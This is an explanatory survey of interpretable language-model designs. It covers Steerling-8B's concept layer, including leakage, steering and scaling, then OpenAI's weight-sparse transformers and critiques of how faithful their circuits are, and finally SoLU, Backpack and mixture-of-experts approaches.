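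Many unknown concepts may also be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one after the tokens it promotes. Some promote British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, or broken Unicode characters. The unknown concepts typically scored 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known ones, though a judge model rated the two groups about equally crisp. Many of the names may be right, but they are post-hoc explanations of what the model happened to learn, so they need the same checks as descriptions of neurons or autoencoder latents.

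The company checks the names of known concepts in a similar way. A judge model sees the tokens that a concept promotes and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's label. Steerling-8B averages 3.77, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means most of the tokens fit. The rating depends on what a concept does to the output, not on what activates it. In Morishige's run, the top known concept at the word "Python" promoted tokens such as "TypeString" and "typeName". These would make sense in a program, but they are an odd match for a sentence about a programming language's popularity.

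Steerling-8B's low concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. In one of the researchers' evaluations, the Atlas annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would score about 0.0022. Guide Labs gave better evidence in February, when it reported an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. Roughly, this means the model scores a chunk containing a concept higher than one without it 96.2% of the time.

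### Concept leakage

A known concept can also carry more information than its name suggests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as information about the answer that passes through the concept layer but is not in the concept labels. Suppose "France" has an activation of 0.80 in sentences about Paris and 0.84 in sentences about Lyon. The label is 1 in both cases, so only the activation distinguishes the two cities. This small difference can change the prediction when two answers have similar scores, especially if several concepts vary in this way. The explanation would list "France" in both cases without showing that its activation also encodes the city.

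*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls it task leakage when a concept's value contains extra information about the answer. In inter-concept leakage, one concept contains extra information about another, as when "sports" also encodes gender. Information can also leak through side channels. Steerling-8B has two, the unknown concepts and the residual.

The first training loss can cause leakage because it rewards any activation that helps to predict tokens. Teacher forcing counters this because the predicted activations cannot pass on extra information while the correct labels replace them. It seems to help. In small trial runs, the match between concepts and labels scored about 2.6 out of 5 when teacher forcing was reduced to zero during the main training, and 3.7 when it was kept at half. Steerling-8B kept a score of 3.77 after teacher forcing was phased out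 later. The concept loss also limits leakage by tying the activations to the labels.

Neither the match with labels nor the independence loss measures leakage directly. The independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part, so it would miss a "France" activation that also encodes the city. More direct tests exist for image classifiers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concepts so that their meanings no longer help, then checks whether accuracy falls to chance (10% for ten classes). One earlier design leaked strongly because its final layer could read the class from the exact activations.

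*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. This excess, or leakage, was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the worst of the four designs measured. Another design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer. To test Steerling-8B for leakage, researchers could start by replacing the activations of the known concepts with 0s and 1s from the labels, holding the rest of the state fixed, and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

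### Steering with a concept

Each concept has its own direction, so a user can try to steer the model by adding that direction to its activations. Steerling-8B adds it at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. Morishige asked the model to continue "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is". The continuation began with "its location", but when Morishige increased the concept for landlord and tenant law, it began with "making sure that tenants pay rent on time". At steering strengths of 3 or more, the output collapsed into repeated tokens.

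To suppress a concept, the model subtracts its direction and lowers the logits of the tokens the concept promotes. It lowers only those logits because, when the researchers tried a plain subtraction from the logits for "academic and commercial publishing", the logits of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose.

The concept layer gives every concept its own embedding and a separate activation. Madsen and colleagues write that the separate embeddings avoid superposition, but 33,732 directions in a state of 4,096 numbers still overlap, so moving the state along one also moves it along others.

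In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. Steering raised a judge model's score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues later used 72 concepts and compared steering with prompting, which puts the concept's name and description in the prompt. The scores in the table run from 0 to 2, and the harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

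| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after second phase | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering worked less well overall than prompting. Injection also failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The model had never encountered injected concepts, so in the second phase the researchers added short periods of practice. They injected a concept at tokens that expressed it and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for giving more probability to its characteristic words. This raised the steering score to about the earlier prompting score, though the researchers did not compare the two methods on the same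 version of the model.

The exact split does not predict the effects of this kind of steering because the added direction passes through further transformer layers, which can change it before it reaches the concept layer. The practice also trains the model to respond to injected concepts. A good response shows that a concept can be used to steer the model, but not that the model relied on it for its original answer.

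### What happens before the concept layer

One criticism, in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, is that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong for the last step, since changing a concept while holding the residual fixed does change the logits. The criticism is more serious for explanations of the 32 earlier transformer layers. Those layers may have already determined the answer "Paris", in which case the final state would contain information about France and the concept layer would activate "France" as a by-product. The explanation would look the same as if "France" had led the model to predict "Paris".

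Ismail and colleagues trace a concept's activation back to words in the prompt. This can show that the concept "France" depended on the word "French", but not what the layers did with that word.

The measurement of how much each word influences the model's output also has problems. Guide Labs defines a word's importance as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces the word, but computes the scores with integrated gradients. This method moves the embedding from the mask to the real word in small steps, measures how sensitive the logit is to the movement at each step, and adds up the results.

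Masking and integrated gradients can give different scores. Suppose "New" and "York" together add 4.0 to a logit, but neither adds anything alone. Masking either word removes the full 4.0. The usual version of integrated gradients moves all the words from mask to word embeddings together, and gives each of the two a score of 2.0. It also runs the model on embeddings partway between a mask and a word, which never occur in training. Masking each word in turn and rerunning the model would measure importance as Guide Labs defines it, but would take one run per word.

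To link an output to training data, the system searches an index of about 11 billion chunks for those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues say that the similarity should reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed if the same encoder handles both the output and the chunks. But a different model produced the embeddings in the index, and a small trained network translates Steerling-8B's states to match them. In one test, the index returned a chunk's own entry among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. The queries came from the index, so the test did not check the translation. Even a closely matching chunk might not have caused the output, because the model may have learned the same fact elsewhere.

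### The scaling study

Larger networks might find it easier to bypass named concepts, or might lose more performance by using them. To find out, the researchers trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. At each of several compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model and estimated which size would give the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve to the lowest losses:

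lowest loss = a × computeᵇ

For next-token models, *b* was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%.

The fitted rates of improvement differ between models with and without concepts, and if those rates continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both kinds of model improve at the same rate and that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. They suggest that the difference in fitted rates comes from the smallest models, in which the concept layer takes up about 89% of the weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This is plausible, but it also means that the curves are a poor guide to how much performance large models lose.

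The comparison covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's summary. The trials used 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations with the concept layer and 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ without it, so the two sets overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest trial budget, but it extends the range for only one of the four families.

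Steerling-8B is a better test of whether small models can predict a large one's results. The trial runs predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. For the interpretability metrics, the researchers made one set of predictions from compute alone and another from the number of weights and training tokens.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from weights and tokens | Steerling-8B |
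|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with labels, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in the trial runs, for both next-token and diffusion models. This is encouraging because it suggests that larger models do not route more of their predictions through the residual. The named share could still shrink while concept contribution rises, if the contribution from unknown concepts grows enough.

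The evidence on independence is mixed. Steerling-8B did better than the prediction from compute but not the prediction from weights and tokens, although the report's summary of these results says only that it did better than predicted. The prediction from weights and tokens was 0.62. This method fitted the trial runs better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75% for the compute method. Further training to follow instructions then raised the independence loss to 2.86, worse than either prediction. Concept contribution and the match with labels improved slightly in the same phase, to 0.893 and 3.81.

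### Capability compared with other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, all trained with more compute. The table gives average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
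| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The company says the base model is within about 10% of its peers on average. The six peers average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. Individual comparisons range from a small lead over LLaMA2 to a deficit of nearly 16 points against OLMo 2. LLaDA is the closest match in design, since it also fills in masked tokens, and it scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. The gap is larger after instruction training, when the five peers in the table average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores about 26% lower.

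The concept layer may not be the main cause of the model's weaker scores. The researchers attribute its weak results in mathematics and code to having too little of both in the main training data. They also found that masking too many tokens had lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After they changed the data and the masking for the second phase, its MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%. Ordinary training decisions can therefore change scores by more than the gap the comparison is meant to explain. Isolating the concept layer's effect would require training an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it, on the same text.

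## Training models in which most weights are zero

The 32 transformer layers before Steerling-8B's concept layer are as hard to read as those of any other model. Weights are the same for every prompt, so a researcher who could read them would have an explanation that holds beyond a single prediction. But weights can mislead even when the units they connect have clear meanings. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by training models with so few connections that a person can trace them.

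### Large weights between unrelated parts

A virtual weight measures how strongly one unit acts on a later one through the residual stream. To calculate it, a researcher multiplies each number the earlier unit writes to the stream by the weight with which the later unit reads it, then adds the products. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a unit that writes "French" has a virtual weight of −½ to a unit that reads "dog", even if the two topics never occur together.

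Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They are a by-product of superposition and either fail to improve the model's predictions or make them worse. In a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights does not get rid of the interference weights.

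Turner and colleagues then found interference weights in a trained language model. They rewrote a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. After the text "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the next token should be "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

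The researchers score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities. For a weight that acts directly on one token's logit, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ × average of [(amount added to the logit)² × p(1 − p)]

where p is the token's probability. Suppose the weight for "utions" adds 3 to the logit, but other parts of the model keep p down to 0.0001. At that position, the expression gives about 0.0005. A weight that adds only 1 to the logit of "E", with p at 0.3, gives about 0.1 and so is over 200 times as effective. In the actual model, the weight for "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

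Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight. A negative value means the weight is harmful, as the one for "utions" is whenever it has any effect. Some large weights were helpful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters. But effectiveness predicted helpfulness better than size did. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

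Filtering out the ineffective weights did not make the model readable. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the rewritten model has 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million for a single layer. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better ranking of these weights would not help much, and that researchers need to choose different units.

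### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A connection with a weight of zero can't interfere with anything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each ordinary training step, they kept the largest weights in each table, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a table containing 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.

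The limit on nonzero weights tightens over the first half of training, so a model starts out dense and becomes sparse. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At several points in each layer, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations. One table, which records which token tends to follow which, stays dense so that the model doesn't have to use its few connections to memorise common pairs.

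Leo Gao, the paper's first author, explains the choice to set weights to zero in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Zero weights limit how many other features each feature connects to, which making features active only occasionally does not do. They also leave no interference weights, but Gao says this comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

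### Finding the smallest circuit

To test whether these models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out from a variable's definition whether the variable is a set or a string.

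For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the job. Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node can be a neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets a switch, and a separate round of training adjusts the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. It minimises

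task loss + *k* × number of nodes switched on

where *k* sets how much each extra node costs. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the pretraining data. The researchers usually sought the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86%, on a geometric average.

Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss. Across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing these circuits severely damaged the model's performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

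Part of the factor of 16 may come from how the researchers measure circuit size. They count edges but remove whole nodes, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between its surviving nodes, including any that contribute nothing. They say that removing edges directly would be ideal. Counting nodes would also make the comparison fairer.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. In Python code such as `print("hello`, it works as follows.

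1. The embedding of the opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, writes to the residual stream. Single and double quotes use different channels.
2. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects quotes. It has a positive value for both kinds.
3. A second neuron in the same layer classifies them. It is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
4. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to read and the classifier to decide what to copy.
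5. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing quote at the last token.

Suppose the detector gives the opening quote a score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0. The attention head converts these scores to shares, and the quote's share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%. If the classifier is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head passes about +0.94 or −0.94 to the last token, and the sign determines which quote the model writes.

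The four main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without starting from a task. The other 32 connections show that the parts are not used only for this task, and some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

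### Predicting the model's mistakes

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The other two were harder to understand.

| Task | What the circuit does | Connections of its main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Finds the opening quote and copies its type | 41 |
| Recall a variable's type | Copies the variable's name to its definition, then uses the name to look up the type | 100 |
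| Close a flat or nested list | Averages a signal for open brackets, then checks whether the average is high enough | 283 |

The list circuit provides the best evidence that an explanation matches the model. A nested list needs two closing brackets, and the circuit estimates the depth by averaging the signal from open brackets over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 tokens average 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket among 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

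The full model made this mistake. The researchers could also make it close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. Predicting errors on new inputs is a harder test of a circuit than reproducing the behaviour used to select it. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way, although other methods could have the same weakness.

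This explanation is still a simplification. The researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections, and rescaled two values to make up for parts they considered redundant.

### Capability, size and cost

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Widening the model can avoid some of this tradeoff. Suppose a model has a million nonzero weights spread over 1,000 neurons, so that each neuron has 1,000. If the same million weights are spread over 10,000 neurons, each neuron has only 100, and there are many more ways to arrange them. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model in this way lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

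The benefits of width have not carried over to large models. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called this a challenge in November 2026.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Although multiplying by zero takes no work, AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit into blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion by other means. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, even with better software.

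For this reason, OpenAI does not propose the method for its most capable models. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) describes the aim as a moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people could understand completely. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to the post by asking how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that complex behaviour would produce extremely large circuits, and that people might need automated tools to interpret them.

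### Bridges to an ordinary model

Because dense models need so much less compute, OpenAI also hopes to extract sparse circuits from existing models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

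Training rewards accurate conversion between the two models' activations. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and that of a hybrid, in which the computation begins in one model and crosses to the other at a single point. The sparse model therefore has to produce activations at each layer that the dense model can use, as well as give the same answers.

The researchers tested the bridges by editing the sparse model and transferring the edit to the dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. When they passed this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon, but the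 effect was weaker.

These two edits show that a direction found through the sparse model can steer the dense one, but the dense model may still compute the quote type with a different circuit. The encoder learns which directions to use, much as a sparse autoencoder does, so it could find a useful direction even if the circuits differ.

### Circuits that pruning can create

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reports a replication carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The models had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and were trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. Drori counted nodes, whereas OpenAI counted edges, so the advantage of sparse models does not depend entirely on OpenAI's way of counting.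 The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then ran four kinds of check on whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

The first test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model continues "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and uses "he" after a man's name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for women and "is" for men. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the real behaviour was only somewhat easier to find.

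Drori compared attention in the full and pruned models. On the ordinary pronoun task, one head attends mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The head still works because pruning kept only channels that are nearly zero except on names. Someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names after pruning. Another identified questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

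The last check tested the pruned circuits on a kind of sentence not used in pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori pruned on sentences where the two names differed in gender, so both rules worked, and then tested sentences where the genders were the same. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these test sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in the test. Those circuits used the second rule, which the full model could not have been relying on.

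### Zeros, averages and the search for a good score

OpenAI set removed nodes to their average, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. This choice may explain some of the failures, since Geng and colleagues found zero ablation no better than chance at ranking circuits on one task. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but says the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised by the difference in size, having generally found the opposite in similar experiments, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

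Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits were not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing requires a circuit to keep working when each node outside it takes values from other text. In early tests, they found this much harder to satisfy than a test that sets those nodes to their average values. They argued that averages were still a reasonable check, because putting a model in an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than improve it.

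That argument is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches a huge number of circuits for one that scores well. Even if removing nodes rarely helps by accident, the search can find the rare cases where it does. This happened on the nonsense task when removed nodes were set to zero, and the argument doesn't rule it out when they are set to their averages.

Drori identified one such accident. The final rescaling can compensate for removed nodes, as it can for a removed attention head, so a small contribution may look sufficient on its own. Holding the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. It improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another, so it does not solve the whole problem.

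Another commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to remove. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the correct logit, and two nodes outside it add 2 and −2. Removing both outside nodes leaves the total at 1, so the circuit seems to explain everything. An adversary would remove only the node that adds 2, lowering the total to −1. The commenter added that the adversary needs limits, because it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

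Drori's results concern the pruning method, and Drori says they reveal little about whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. They cast more doubt on the 16-fold figure, an average over automatically pruned circuits, than on the list circuit, because the full model made the mistakes predicted from it. OpenAI has released its models and circuits, so other researchers could repeat the nonsense task and the tests on unfamiliar prompts, using averages instead of zeros, to see whether the failures depend on the zeros or on Drori's small models. To test whether sparse training is worthwhile, Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

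### Adding sparsity to existing models

Several later projects try to get sparse connections without training a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense table of weights with two sparse ones whose product is close to the original. Each number passed between the two tables depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so researchers can treat it as a unit. The paper applies this method to a single table in models with up to 27 billion weights, and to all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 small.

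| Model | Text used (million tokens) | Nonzero weights (million) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, decomposed | 4 | 26.8 | 3.90 |
| Same, after adjusting the nonzero weights | 21 | 26.8 | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 | 26.8 | 3.45 |

The decomposed model needed less than 1% as much text to reach the same loss, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. When Yan and colleagues compared circuits, the two approaches were broadly similar on two of four tasks. On the other two, including the one about Mary and John, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm or even helped, so the circuit was not necessary for the behaviour.

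This is a weak test of OpenAI's approach. Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model themselves and did not limit its activations. About a third of its weights were nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models. They also chose circuits by estimating each unit's effect, which Gao and colleagues had found to work far worse than learning the switches.

Deleting weights from a finished model may not make it any easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on an image model and found that its circuits, which had included 7.3% of the attention heads and feed-forward units, grew by 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points. A finished model already depends on the connections it has, whereas a model that learns with few connections can organise its computation around them. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains a finished model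 further while limiting which tokens each position reads from, so that the model can adapt. Even when most weights are zero, a person still has to make sense of the others, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines them one at a time.

### Limiting activations instead

A model can also keep all its weights and use only a few neurons at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could contribute at each token. A judge model used descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons.

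Its circuits were also small. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The researchers found these circuits by searching for the best set of neurons to keep while setting all others to zero, so the circuits need the same checks as Drori's.

The increase in model size this approach requires looks modest at small scale. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of neurons in each layer and the number that can be active. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. The result is not evidence about interference, because each neuron still connects to the whole residual stream, and a person tracing a circuit through the weights would still have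 to work out which connections matter.

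## Prototypes, word senses, experts and activation functions

Designers have also constrained parts of a model other than its weights and active neurons. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues groups designs by what makes them readable. Some use operations simple enough to plot (functional transparency), some tie variables to concepts (concept alignment), and some keep different kinds of meaning in separate directions (representational decomposability). Others divide the model into modules and choose among them for each input (explicit modularisation), and others train the model to use few connections or activations at a time (latent sparsity induction). Concept layers are an example of concept alignment and sparse weights are an example of latent sparsity induction, though one design can belong to several groups.

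Functional transparency has been hard to scale. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, for example, puts a learned curve on each connection in place of a single weight, so a person can plot what each connection does. But Gao and colleagues cite evidence that these networks need a lot of compute, are unstable to train and perform worse than ordinary networks at larger sizes.

Making one part of a model readable can reduce accuracy. Less obviously, it can also push the hard-to-read computation into another part, as happened with an activation function from 2022.

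### An activation function that makes neurons compete

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. The usual functions treat each neuron separately, whereas theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' totals, and softmax turns it into shares that add up to one. Multiplying each total by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature keeps most of its strength if it has its own neuron, but loses most of it if it is spread over many. As a result, training should tend to give each feature its own neuron.

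In blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear idea of what activated 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest model. But SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread. The table shows its effect on a feature with its own neuron and on a weaker feature spread over two.

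| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is ten times the largest in the second, but after the LayerNorm it is less than twice as large. Later layers receive the normalised values, but the researchers judged the neurons by their values before normalisation. They suspect that the LayerNorm improved performance partly because it allowed superposition to continue in small activations, where people are unlikely to look.

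The competition also cancels out. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same number, and LayerNorm removes any common scaling, so

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

A model trained with the right-hand version, in which no neuron affects another before the LayerNorm, would behave identically. The exponential still amplifies large values most, so features may still tend to align with single neurons. But the division changes which texts seem to activate a neuron most, so part of the gain from 35% to 60% could come from where the researchers measured the activations.

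Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU a net gain because people could understand more of the neurons. That judgment is reasonable for someone exploring a model, but less helpful for someone who wants to rule out a dangerous feature, since SoLU may have made the unreadable features even harder to find. The need for a special activation function also looks less clear now that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

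### Several fixed meanings for each word

A Backpack model constrains the representation of words. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word in the vocabulary several lists of numbers, called sense vectors, that stay the same in every text. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, in a sum that *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) writes essentially as follows:

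final state = sum over words j and senses ℓ of α(ℓ, j) × C(ℓ, j)

C(ℓ, j) is sense vector ℓ of word j, and α(ℓ, j) is a non-negative weight that depends on the whole text. The unembedding turns the final state into logits. Suppose one sense of "nurse" adds 2.0 to the logit of "she" and 0.5 to the logit of "he" when its weight is 1. When its weight is 0.4, it adds 0.8 and 0.2, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A person can therefore work out once which words a sense promotes and rely on that result in every context.

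Hewitt and colleagues found that each word's sense vectors came to encode different aspects of the word. They traced a source of gender bias to one sense vector and suppressed that sense throughout the model. Their model needed 170 million weights to match the loss of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million.

The weights α come from a transformer that is as hard to read as any other. A person can see that a sense of "nurse" received a weight of 0.4, but not why. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may struggle when words change each other's meaning. In "hot dog", the model has to build the meaning of the food from the fixed senses of "hot" and "dog". The transformer can recognise the phrase and choose weights that produce the right sum, but then much of the phrase's meaning is worked out inside the transformer. A long text also has thousands of these weights, which together could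 steer a prediction in ways that no single sense suggests, much as a concept's exact activation can leak information that its name leaves out.

### Experts that specialise by document

Mixture-of-experts models already have visible modules, since a router picks a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Developers adopted this design for efficiency, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in existing models mix fewer unrelated meanings than ordinary feed-forward layers. It also reports that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects.

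*EMO* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, tries to make groups of experts specialise by subject. It relies on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. The router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token must use experts from that pool. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* explains that the model averages the router's preferences over the document and keeps the experts the router selects most often. This method avoids assigning experts to subjects in advance, which would require labels for all the training text and build in human biases through the choice of subjects.

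Suppose a layer has eight experts and each token uses two. In an ordinary model, the tokens of a biology article could together use all eight. If the article is assigned a pool of three, its tokens can use only those three, and other biology articles will probably get a similar pool. Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), reports that the model performs nearly as well on a given task with just 12.5% of its experts. This is good evidence of modularity because the other experts are absent during the test.

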